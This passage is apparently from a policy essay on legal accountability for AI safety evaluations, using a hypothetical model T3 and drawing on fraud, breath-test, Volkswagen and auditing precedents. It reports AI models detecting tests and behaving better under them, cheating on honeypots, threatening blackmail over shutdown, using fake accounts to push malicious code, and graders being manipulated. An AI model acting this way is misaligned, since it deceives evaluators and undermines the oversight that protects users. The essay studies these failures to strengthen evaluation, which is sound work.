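The person who can change the grader may not work for the evaluator. For example, Oxbow might use a free grader maintained by a volunteer. The UK Act covers public functions and work for a business, employer or organisation, so a lone volunteer could fall outside it. A law on AI evaluations should therefore apply its conflict-of-interest rules to anyone who can alter the grader, whether or not they work for the evaluator.

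### Whether anyone can deceive a machine

Older English offences of deception required a human who believed something false, so a machine could not be the victim of the deception. In *DPP v Ray*, a House of Lords case from the 1970s, a student ate a restaurant meal, decided not to pay, and waited for the waiter to leave the room before running out. The judges upheld the conviction because the waiter had still believed that the student was an honest customer.

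Parliament dealt with this problem in the Fraud Act 2006. Under section 2(5), a person can make a false statement by submitting it to a device that responds without human involvement. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give the example of typing a number into a card reader. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had called such a provision unnecessary, though it accepted that the law was unclear.

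The offence depends on what the defendant did and knew, so nobody has to believe the statement. The defendant must act dishonestly, know that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend a gain or a loss, but the gain need not happen. If an executive at Tarn uploaded a more cautious version of T3 to Oxbow's automated test system and labelled it as the version on sale, the executive could be guilty even if the real version would have passed.

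Manipulating a grader is harder to classify because it need not involve a false statement of fact. People have got AI graders to award undeserved scores. A prosecutor could argue that submitting answers for marking implies that they are genuine, since the Act covers statements implied by conduct. A law on AI evaluations could avoid the need for that argument by banning any deliberate attempt to influence a grader other than by improving the model.

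In most evaluations, someone at the evaluator reads the final score and signs the report, so a lie to the automated grader also deceives a human. The old difficulty of whether a machine can be deceived arises only when software issues the clearance by itself. In that case, there is also some doubt about whether anyone has granted a clearance.

### Whether an automated result is a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest that he had asked it to cancel. In December 2014 a tax officer typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January. The letter said this sum included interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and it cancelled only a small part of the interest.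 The officer had not read the letter before it went out and had not decided anything about the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the tax office's letter naturally read as settling the whole debt. But two of them held that the office had not decided to cancel the interest. A decision required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward sign of that conclusion, and nobody had gone through that process. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

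Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted that such cases would be rare, because government departments already used software to make decisions in bulk. He compared the letter to one that a typist gets wrong and the official who dictated it signs without checking. He thought it would cause confusion if an agency could disown a letter by giving evidence of what its officer had been thinking. The bank might also have lent money that it otherwise would not have. An attempt to take the case to Australia's highest court failed, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

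Suppose an authority's software reads Oxbow's scores and issues T3's certificate without any official looking at the file. On the majority's reasoning, the authority may have made no decision, and T3 would have no certificate even if every test had been run honestly. The authority could then disown an embarrassing certificate without proving a bribe or a fault, and the hospital group would be as badly off as Pintarich's bank. Kerr's approach works better here because the certificate would stay in force until somebody had a reason to set it aside and did so.

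The ruling may not cover automated certificates. The majority described what a decision generally involves and accepted that this might not apply to every issue. The tax officer also never intended the letter to deal with the interest, whereas an authority that automates its certificates intends the software to issue them. Legislators can remove the doubt in one sentence. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that treats a computer's decision as the agency's own.

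### Breath tests that nobody could repeat

A grader can also fail without anyone bribing or deceiving it. The nearest precedents involve machines that measure alcohol in drivers' breath. In New Jersey, police have to recalibrate each machine every six months. They heat an alcohol solution to about 34 degrees Celsius, the temperature of human breath, and check it with a thermometer that meets a national standard. Prosecutors charged a police sergeant, Marc Dennis, with skipping the thermometer check and falsely certifying that he had followed procedure. Machines that Dennis had calibrated had tested 20,667 people. One of those people, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty to drunk driving solely because of her reading.

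In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the state argued that the missing thermometer check made no real difference. The procedure used two other temperature probes, and the state said ten things would have to go wrong at once to produce a bad result. The Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously disagreed. The machine's manufacturer had made and calibrated both probes, so one mistake in its laboratory could affect both, and the thermometer was the only independent check. Three fairly minor errors could be enough to spoil a calibration unnoticed. An expert testified that an error of one degree would shift a reading by 7%, which could push a driver just below the legal limit over it.

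The court excluded all the results because the state, which had the burden of proof, could not show how large the error might be. It did not find that any particular reading was wrong. The judges vacated Cassidy's conviction, although she had since died, and let other convicted defendants seek relief. Over 13,000 of the cases had ended in findings of guilt, according to an order that put a retired judge in charge of them (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 2019).

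Finding everyone affected took much longer. Thomas Zingis faced a heavier sentence for drunk driving in 2018 because of a 2012 conviction. Prosecutors said that the faulty calibrations had not affected the county where he was convicted in 2012, and that he would have received a notice if they had affected his case. But the state had neither identified everyone the machines had tested nor notified everyone entitled to a notice. In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), almost six years after the first ruling, the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered the state to publish the calibration records and a redacted spreadsheet of 236,664 tests, so that people could match a conviction to a machine. An evaluator could avoid most of this work by recording the exact version of the grader beside every score.

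Massachusetts had a similar problem with a later machine from the same manufacturer. Until September 2014, the state's alcohol testing office had no written procedure for calibrating the machine, and staff passed on the method by word of mouth. In 2017, a judge found that the machine could produce reliable results but that the office's method before September 2014 had not produced them.

It then emerged that the office had deliberately withheld from that judge 432 calibration worksheets that recorded failures. Only 11 of the 1,976 worksheets it had handed over recorded a failure, a rate below 1%, compared with about 18% in the full set. The office's head considered the failures irrelevant because every machine had passed before police used it. An evaluator could make the same argument after adjusting a grader until it passed its own checks, so evaluators should have to disclose every attempt.

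In *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court excluded nearly eight years of breath-test results from future trials. About 27,000 people no longer had to prove misconduct, but those who had pleaded guilty still had to show that the misconduct had affected their decision to do so. The court had dismissed every case tied to one of the drug laboratories, but it declined to do the same here because prosecutors can prove drunk driving in other ways. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) later refused to reverse a conviction automatically where the driver had crashed into a house and the other evidence was overwhelming.

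Both states' highest courts excluded the machine readings but did not automatically overturn the convictions. An authority could likewise discard a broken grader's scores and ask whether the other evidence still supports the clearance. It might, if human experts had also spent five weeks attacking T3 and had read the replies themselves. The clearance would have no support left if it depended on the grader alone, as Cassidy's conviction depended on the machine.

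### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters after its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls at their branches. Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then abolished that requirement, and courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. This helped the Post Office, because a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon had to find such evidence in a system that other people controlled.

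The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame for the shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2024 Parliament passed a statute quashing hundreds of convictions, without requiring each person to show that Horizon had caused the shortfall. The statute did not cover the roughly 100 subpostmasters prosecuted by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported that the reviews of those cases were still dragging on.

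The Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025. A presumption that graders work would be a mistake, whatever the right rule is for ordinary office software. A hospital patient who suspects that Oxbow's grader was faulty cannot inspect it, but Oxbow can test it in an afternoon. Anyone who relies on a grader's score should have to produce results from such tests, as New Jersey had to for its breath machines.

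### How accurate AI graders are

The usual way to test a grader is to give it answers that experts have already labelled, but the overall rate of agreement can mislead. If 40 of 1,000 test answers are harmful, a grader that labels every answer harmless matches the experts 96% of the time and misses all 40 harmful answers. An authority should therefore ask what share of the harmful answers the grader caught.

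An evaluator may also use a grading model to make overall judgments, such as whether a developer's safety case (its written argument that a model is safe enough) is convincing. That is much harder than deciding whether an answer contains working instructions for a weapon, and experts may disagree. Suppose experts have picked the stronger safety case in each of 100 pairs, and the grading model makes the same pick in 60. Coin tosses would match at least 60 of the experts' picks about one time in 35. If a second group of experts matched the first on 75 pairs, the grading model would be closer to guessing than to expert judgment, and nobody should base a clearance on its verdict.

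Researchers have found that models often score their own answers higher than equally good answers from other sources. If Oxbow used a version of T3 to grade T3, the grader might have been too generous for the same reason. The legal tests for bias don't fit this kind of bias well, because the grader has no money or career at stake.

An automated grader's bias is easier to measure than a judge's. In *Williams*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to ask how one judge had influenced the others because nobody could measure that influence. Oxbow could give the grader 500 replies from T3 and 500 equally harmful ones from other models, with the models' names removed, and compare the scores. If the grader passed T3's replies more often, Oxbow would know roughly how large the bias was. A grader from another developer would be safer, for the same reason that New Jersey wanted a thermometer from outside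 the manufacturer's laboratory.

### Repairing a grader and running it again

Nobody can retest a driver's breath from 2012, which is partly why the courts had to rely on presumptions. But Oxbow can save T3's replies, repair the grader and grade them again. Suppose the faulty grader counted every reply containing an apology as a refusal. It found 12 harmful replies out of 2,000, and T3 passed. The repaired grader finds 58, over the limit of 20, so the fault changed the result. Marl's model still passes, because its count rises only from 9 to 14.

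This directly answers the question courts struggle with under the harmless error rule, and it may take hours instead of weeks. The view that only material faults count therefore suits an accidental fault in a grader better than it suits a bribed human. If an engineer took money to alter the grader, the bribe would still count against T3 even after a clean second result.

Regrading the same replies also cannot fix an evaluation in which the grader's verdicts guided the attacks. Suppose T3's first dangerous reply began with an apology and the faulty grader marked it as a refusal. The attacking model would have dropped that approach and tried something else. The saved file would then be missing the most dangerous replies, because the attacks that would have produced them were never run. Oxbow would have to rerun the whole test on the version of T3 it tested in March.

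The second marking needs both the old grader and the repaired one, because comparing their labels shows what the fault changed. Running the old grader may be difficult if Oxbow rented it over the internet and the supplier has since updated or retired it. Graders can also label the same reply differently on different runs. If ten runs of the repaired grader found between 17 and 24 harmful replies, T3 would pass on some runs and fail on others. Experts should then read the replies on which the runs disagree. Reading thirty replies would take about an hour and a half.

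Someone independent should also approve the repair before anyone sees the new totals. Otherwise Oxbow could try one repair after another until T3 passed and report only the last one.

### One fault in many clearances

One corrupt person can do only a limited amount of work, though Annie Dookhan's misconduct at a Boston drug laboratory still put more than 40,000 cases in doubt. A widely used automated grader could mark that many answers in a day for evaluators worldwide, and a fault in it would affect every clearance that relied on its scores.

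Suppose 20 evaluation firms have each issued 50 clearances, and any grader has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If each firm uses its own grader, on average one firm's 50 clearances will be in doubt, and the other 19 firms can check them. If all 20 firms share one grader, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 clearances are in doubt. The average is still 50, but if the shared grader is faulty, no firm has a sound one to check the clearances with.

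A second evaluation is also weaker if it uses the same grader as the first. If the authority sends T3 to a new firm that uses Oxbow's grader, both firms will probably miss the same dangerous replies, even if they are honest. Before appointing a firm, the authority should ask which grader it uses and require a different one from the first evaluation's.

When someone finds a fault in a shared grader, the authority should ban that version the same day. It need not immediately suspend all 1,000 clearances, since each firm can regrade its saved replies with a repaired grader, starting with the models that could do the most harm. Models that now fail should come off the market during an investigation. If a firm has not kept the replies, the authority should disregard its scores, as with the breath readings in New Jersey, and the developer should have to get the model retested unless other evidence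 supports the clearance.

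## When the tested model behaves differently because it is being tested

Suppose that nobody bribed anyone, Oxbow's testers were careful and their grader worked. In March, T3 gave harmful help with 10 of Oxbow's 2,000 dangerous requests, under the limit of 20. In October, Tarn reviews 2,000 similar requests from real users and finds that T3 helped with 60 of them. Tarn's engineers also notice that T3 often wrote in its reasoning during the March tests that it might be in a test. Oxbow's report accurately describes what T3 did in March, but it is a poor guide to how T3 responds to customers.

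### Volkswagen's test mode

The closest legal precedent is the Volkswagen diesel case. On 18 September 2015, the EPA sent Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 482,000 diesel cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years. The cars' software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect emissions tests. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

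One argument in the notice did not require the EPA to void any certificate, because a certificate could be valid and still cover none of the cars sold under it. A certificate covered only cars that matched the maker's application in all material respects. Volkswagen's applications had not mentioned the software, so the cars it sold did not match them, and the certificates had never covered those cars.

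The Court of Justice of the European Union considered similar software in case C-693/18, which came out of a French criminal investigation. EU law bans "defeat devices", design elements that weaken a car's emission controls in normal use. In December 2020 the court held that a program that improves the controls whenever it detects the approval test is a defeat device, even if the same improvement occasionally occurs on the road. The law allows an exception to protect the engine, but the court limited it to sudden damage, not gradual wear or clogging.

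Germany's vehicle authority had already ordered Volkswagen, in October 2015, to recall about 2.4 million cars and remove the software. It left the approvals in force on that condition. Annulling them could have forced owners who had done nothing wrong to stop driving their cars.

### If nobody designed the deception

A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive the regulators. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that multiplied fast, so they measured the rate of multiplication in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to multiply fast in every episode except the tests, although nobody intended this and the organisms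 could not plan. Training that rewards a model for behaving well in artificial scenarios could have a similar effect.

It is hard to call T3's clearance void without a deceiver. Denning's principle requires fraud, and most of the EPA's grounds for voiding a certificate require that somebody knew information was false or incomplete. Tarn told Oxbow everything it knew in March. The European ban on defeat devices would also fit badly, because it covers design elements that react to driving conditions for a purpose, and nobody designed T3 to behave differently under test. A ban for AI would have to refer to the effect on the test result rather than the purpose.

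The EPA's other argument, that the certificate never covered the product, looks more promising but is harder to apply to T3. It worked against Volkswagen because the company had to describe the cars' parts and left out one that mattered. Tarn cannot list T3's behaviors in the same way, since nobody knows them all. If the clearance identifies T3 by its files, it covers the T3 that customers use, because the files are the same. If it covers only a model that behaves as T3 did in March, it may never have covered T3.

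That second reading would be hard on the hospital group, which would learn in October that it had been using an uncleared system since May. Nothing on the clearance would have warned the group, and Radcliffe raised the same objection in Kathleen Smith's case. It seems fairer to treat the clearance as valid for the past but allow it to be withdrawn for the future. From the day Tarn learns of the gap, nobody who knows about it should rely on Oxbow's score as evidence of how T3 treats real users. If T3 needed a European certificate, Article 44 of the EU AI Act would suit this case because it does not require misconduct.

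The authority could also withdraw only part of the clearance, letting T3 continue sorting messages but stopping it from answering questions about pathogens. The hospital group can check the sorting by comparing T3's order for real messages with the order a nurse would choose, and T3's reaction to Oxbow's tests does not weaken that evidence.

Germany's choice of repair is harder to copy. An engineer can check a repaired car by driving it on the road with measuring equipment attached. If Tarn retrains T3, the new version may behave better, or it may just mention tests less often. Before accepting the repair, the authority should see a lower rate of harmful replies in real use, or in tests that T3 demonstrably cannot distinguish from real use.

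### What would show that the test changed the behaviour

The gap between 10 harmful replies and 60 does not prove that T3 reacted to being tested, because real users may have asked better questions than Oxbow did. The clearance is a poor guide either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better questions would fix an unrealistic test but might not help if the model recognises tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newer models can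 also often detect when they are being tested.

A figure like 96% does not show that the model behaved differently, because the model may have considered that it might be in a test and carried on as usual. It may also suspect a test in most of its ordinary work. If T3 suspected a test in 96% of tests and 95% of customers' requests, its suspicion would hardly help it tell the two apart.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measure Anthropic has that comes closer to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal signals reviews the transcript of each test, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

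As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. This is the information a regulator most needs. The change might be harmless, such as telling the user that a scenario looks artificial.

Evaluators can detect this effect by running a model on the same task many times and varying only what it can infer about being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a comparison for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The task was a honeypot, which offers the model an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without any hint, and in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating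 rate went from 57% to 53%.

These results are tentative because they come from a single trap and a blunt sentence that real users would never write, which peralice chose because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. But peralice also found a difference in behaviour without any announcement. Across a set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Yet on an ordinary programming task, Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the scoring method. A buyer who saw only the trap results would think Fable 5.2 far more honest than Opus 5.5, when part of the difference may come from recognising traps.

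Researchers can also change the model instead of the prompt. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never did. They then switched off internal signals linked to ideas such as "fake" and "fictional" and ran the scenario again. According to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*, the model now threatened blackmail some of the time. This is stronger evidence than a count of the times a model says it suspects a test, though switching off signals might disturb the model in other ways. Switching off the same number of unrelated signals would help rule that out.

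Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then repeated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

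Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This rule is sensible for clearances, since a developer whose model fails should not be able to discard the result because the model thought nobody would get hurt. A pass deserves more suspicion than a failure, because a model that notices a test will usually have more to gain from behaving well. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in these tests because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

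### How much a pass is still worth

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much the value of a test result depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. In their example, an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a coding model is misaligned, meaning that it would sometimes produce insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned model did so in a random 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean pass would then be excellent evidence of safety.

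Suppose instead that a misaligned model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises and misbehaves in 1% of the others. Only the tests it fails to recognise then count as evidence.

| Share of the 1,000 tests that the model recognises | Tests that count | Chance that a model with a clean pass is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 27% |
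| 95% | 50 | 38% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

The evidence is still strong if half the tests are lost because the model recognises them. If nearly all are lost, the evaluator knows little more than before testing, and adding more tests of the same kind barely helps. This assumes the worst case, in which every recognised test is lost. A real model may recognise a test and still behave as it normally would.

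Anthropic accepts that test awareness weakens its own evidence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic considers its measurements of this awareness imperfect. The company builds some of its tests from records of real internal work to make them more realistic. It also relies on the arguments that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that safeguards would probably limit any harm.

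According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic accepted in November that Mythos 5.2's greater abilities had weakened several of its claims, including the claim that its alignment tests show that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. Anthropic still concluded that the risk is low because it thought the remaining arguments were enough. thezvi tentatively agreed, but worried that if each new model is judged by its small difference from the last, an argument could stay in use after it stops being credible.

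Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of their training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither.

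A clearance can remain valid without one piece of evidence if other evidence supports it, just as some drunk-driving convictions stood without the breath test. But METR found the model's limited abilities the most convincing support, and a more capable model would remove that support. More capable models also seem to recognise more tests. Whoever issues a clearance that depends on a model's limited abilities should therefore state that dependence, and, in line with Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the clearance should lapse when the developer releases a stronger version.

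### What a developer must disclose once it knows

Tarn can claim good faith only until it learns of the gap. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests showing that Volkswagen's diesels polluted far more than they should. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen spent the following year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted to the software only when regulators would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation. If Tarn kept advertising Oxbow's report after October, it would be deceiving its customers too, even though nobody had meant T3 to recognise the tests.

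Existing rules come close to requiring disclosure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Apollo Research (2026) summarises it, calls for rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty. A developer that knew its model behaved differently in tests could hardly claim to have met these standards without disclosing it. The FRONTIER Act's correction procedure would not help, because an IVO cannot correct a finding over a difference it does not know about. An AI law should therefore require a developer that knows its model behaves differently in tests to tell the evaluator and the authority.

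Developers already disclose some cases of this. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported that the model had recognised a test of web searching and decrypted the answers. That test measured ability rather than safety, but the report let readers discount the score. Reporting only how often a model suspects a test is less useful. If most new models suspect that they are being tested, the hospital group will learn nothing about T3 in particular from a notice that it does too. Tarn should report how often T3 suspects a test in evaluations and in ordinary use, and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

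A developer that must disclose what it knows may choose not to find out. The authority can prevent this by requiring the comparison before it accepts the clearance. The evaluator can also refuse to reach a conclusion. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. If Oxbow had written something similar in March, Tarn would not have received a clearance.

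Small differences between tests and real use are inevitable, so the duty to report should apply when a difference could realistically have changed the result. T3's 60 harmful replies are three times its limit, so Tarn should report them within days, without waiting to work out why they happened.

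## Who should choose and pay the evaluator, and how its work is checked

Tarn chose Oxbow and paid its fee, so Oxbow had a reason to please Tarn long before anyone offered a bribe. The best evidence on whether a different arrangement makes evaluators more honest comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

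### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and if the authorities found its reports inaccurate, they could revoke its certification and void its reports on other factories.

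Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that typically cost around $800 to do properly, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mainly as a formality.

The researchers used a lottery to move about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to a new system. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges did unannounced repeat tests, called back-checks, on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

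Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms.

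Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties for factories far over a limit, so those factories risked the most from an honest audit. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

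The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped just as accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business no matter who paid the fee. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and still write a false report. Two years is also too short to tell whether the engineers would eventually collude with the auditors.

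Under the old system, Gujarat's auditors risked their certification and their other reports by filing false readings, but they filed them anyway because hardly anyone checked. A law that voided every clearance from a corrupt evaluator would probably do as little to deter Oxbow if nobody repeated Oxbow's tests.

### What would be different for AI

According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a central fund for AI evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The cost would be small. If six large developers each needed two $1 million evaluations a year, the fund would need $12 million, or $2 million per developer, which is 0.04% of the revenue of a company that takes in $5 billion.

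But a fund is not enough if developers still decide which evaluators to let in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must watch what they say if they want developers to invite them again. A lottery would remove that worry if the law also made developers give the chosen firm full access. What Oxbow wrote about Tarn this year would then not affect its chance of being assigned to Tarn next year.

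A lottery needs enough qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and they offered to do more audits than the experiment needed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the most advanced AI models at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Many of these organisations concentrate on one kind of danger. Suppose five firms can test T3 for hacking, but only two can test it for biological weapons, and one of those two has advised Tarn. That leaves only one eligible firm for the biology lottery. Evaluators may also need longer assignments. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor first has to learn a client's business, and an AI evaluator has much to learn about a developer's systems.

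Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be harder still. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods as the auditors, so a large gap between the two readings suggested that the audit was inaccurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test setting. Two careful evaluators could therefore disagree about T3. If Oxbow earned a bonus for agreeing with a second firm, its best strategy would be to run the standard tests and stop looking for new dangers. A bonus for each serious fault that another firm later confirms would encourage it to keep looking.

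Honest reports also need consequences if they are to change what companies do. In Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution were mainly those facing heavy penalties. The White House accord imposes no penalties, so even excellent evaluators might not change much at the companies that signed it.

### Letting developers hire, under stricter rules

Brundage and colleagues would let developers keep hiring their evaluators for now, but under rules like those for financial auditors. Payment could not depend on the result, and the lead auditor could not own shares in the developer. An audit firm could not sell consulting to a company it audits, and people moving between the two would have to wait before working on an audit. The firm would also have to avoid depending on one client. Other professions often limit one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, though Brundage and colleagues think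 AI may need a higher limit because there are so few developers. Oxbow, which gets 60% of its income from Tarn in the earlier example, would almost certainly exceed even that.

Their assurance levels show buyers how much checking an audit involved. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, an audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. The second-level auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the tested model is the one on sale, which should reveal a simple swap like sending Oxbow a more cautious version of T3. Audits at either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

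The main advantage of these rules is that developers could adopt most of them without a new law. But an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that avoid this problem, but recommended none because there is so little evidence.

Financial auditing shows how far such rules can go. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. The Act also set up a nonprofit board that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects those firms' work and can fine them. Three former heads of the SEC, the US securities regulator, wanted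 to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress only required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate after five years. A committee of the company's board of directors now hires the auditor, but the company still pays for the audit.

The White House accord follows part of this model. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes text in which each company agrees that its outside auditors will report to an independent committee of its board. That should help if the problem is an executive like Tarn's, but it will help less if the whole board wants a quick release.

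Rotating evaluators probably does little by itself. Gujarat already made factories change audit firms after three years, but each new firm had the same reason to please the factory as the last. There is a better case for inspecting auditors, although BF Borgers still produced defective audits for hundreds of clients under the American inspection system. Brundage and colleagues want a similar inspection board for AI, with the power to repeat an audit and cancel an auditor's accreditation. California took a smaller step in September, when it passed one law setting standards for verification organisations and another creating a register of evaluators. A group of experts was due to advise in November on what should count as an adequate audit.

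### Competing licensed verifiers

Other proposals would give private verifiers more power. Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and the policy writer Dean Ball's "private governance". Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Under these proposals, the government would decide how safe AI systems must be and license several private organisations to check them. Developers would choose one of these organisations, and in some versions its approval would protect them from certain lawsuits.

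Supporters think that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than officials can, and that competition will improve their methods. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that the FRONTIER Act would create a profession of people who understand advanced AI but do not work for the companies building it. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom staff member compares verification to an independent crash test, which goes further than checking whether a company kept its promises.

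Competition improves a service when customers want it to be good, but a developer choosing a verifier may just want to pass. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies also had government approval. Something similar happened in Gujarat, where certified auditors competed until an audit cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include.

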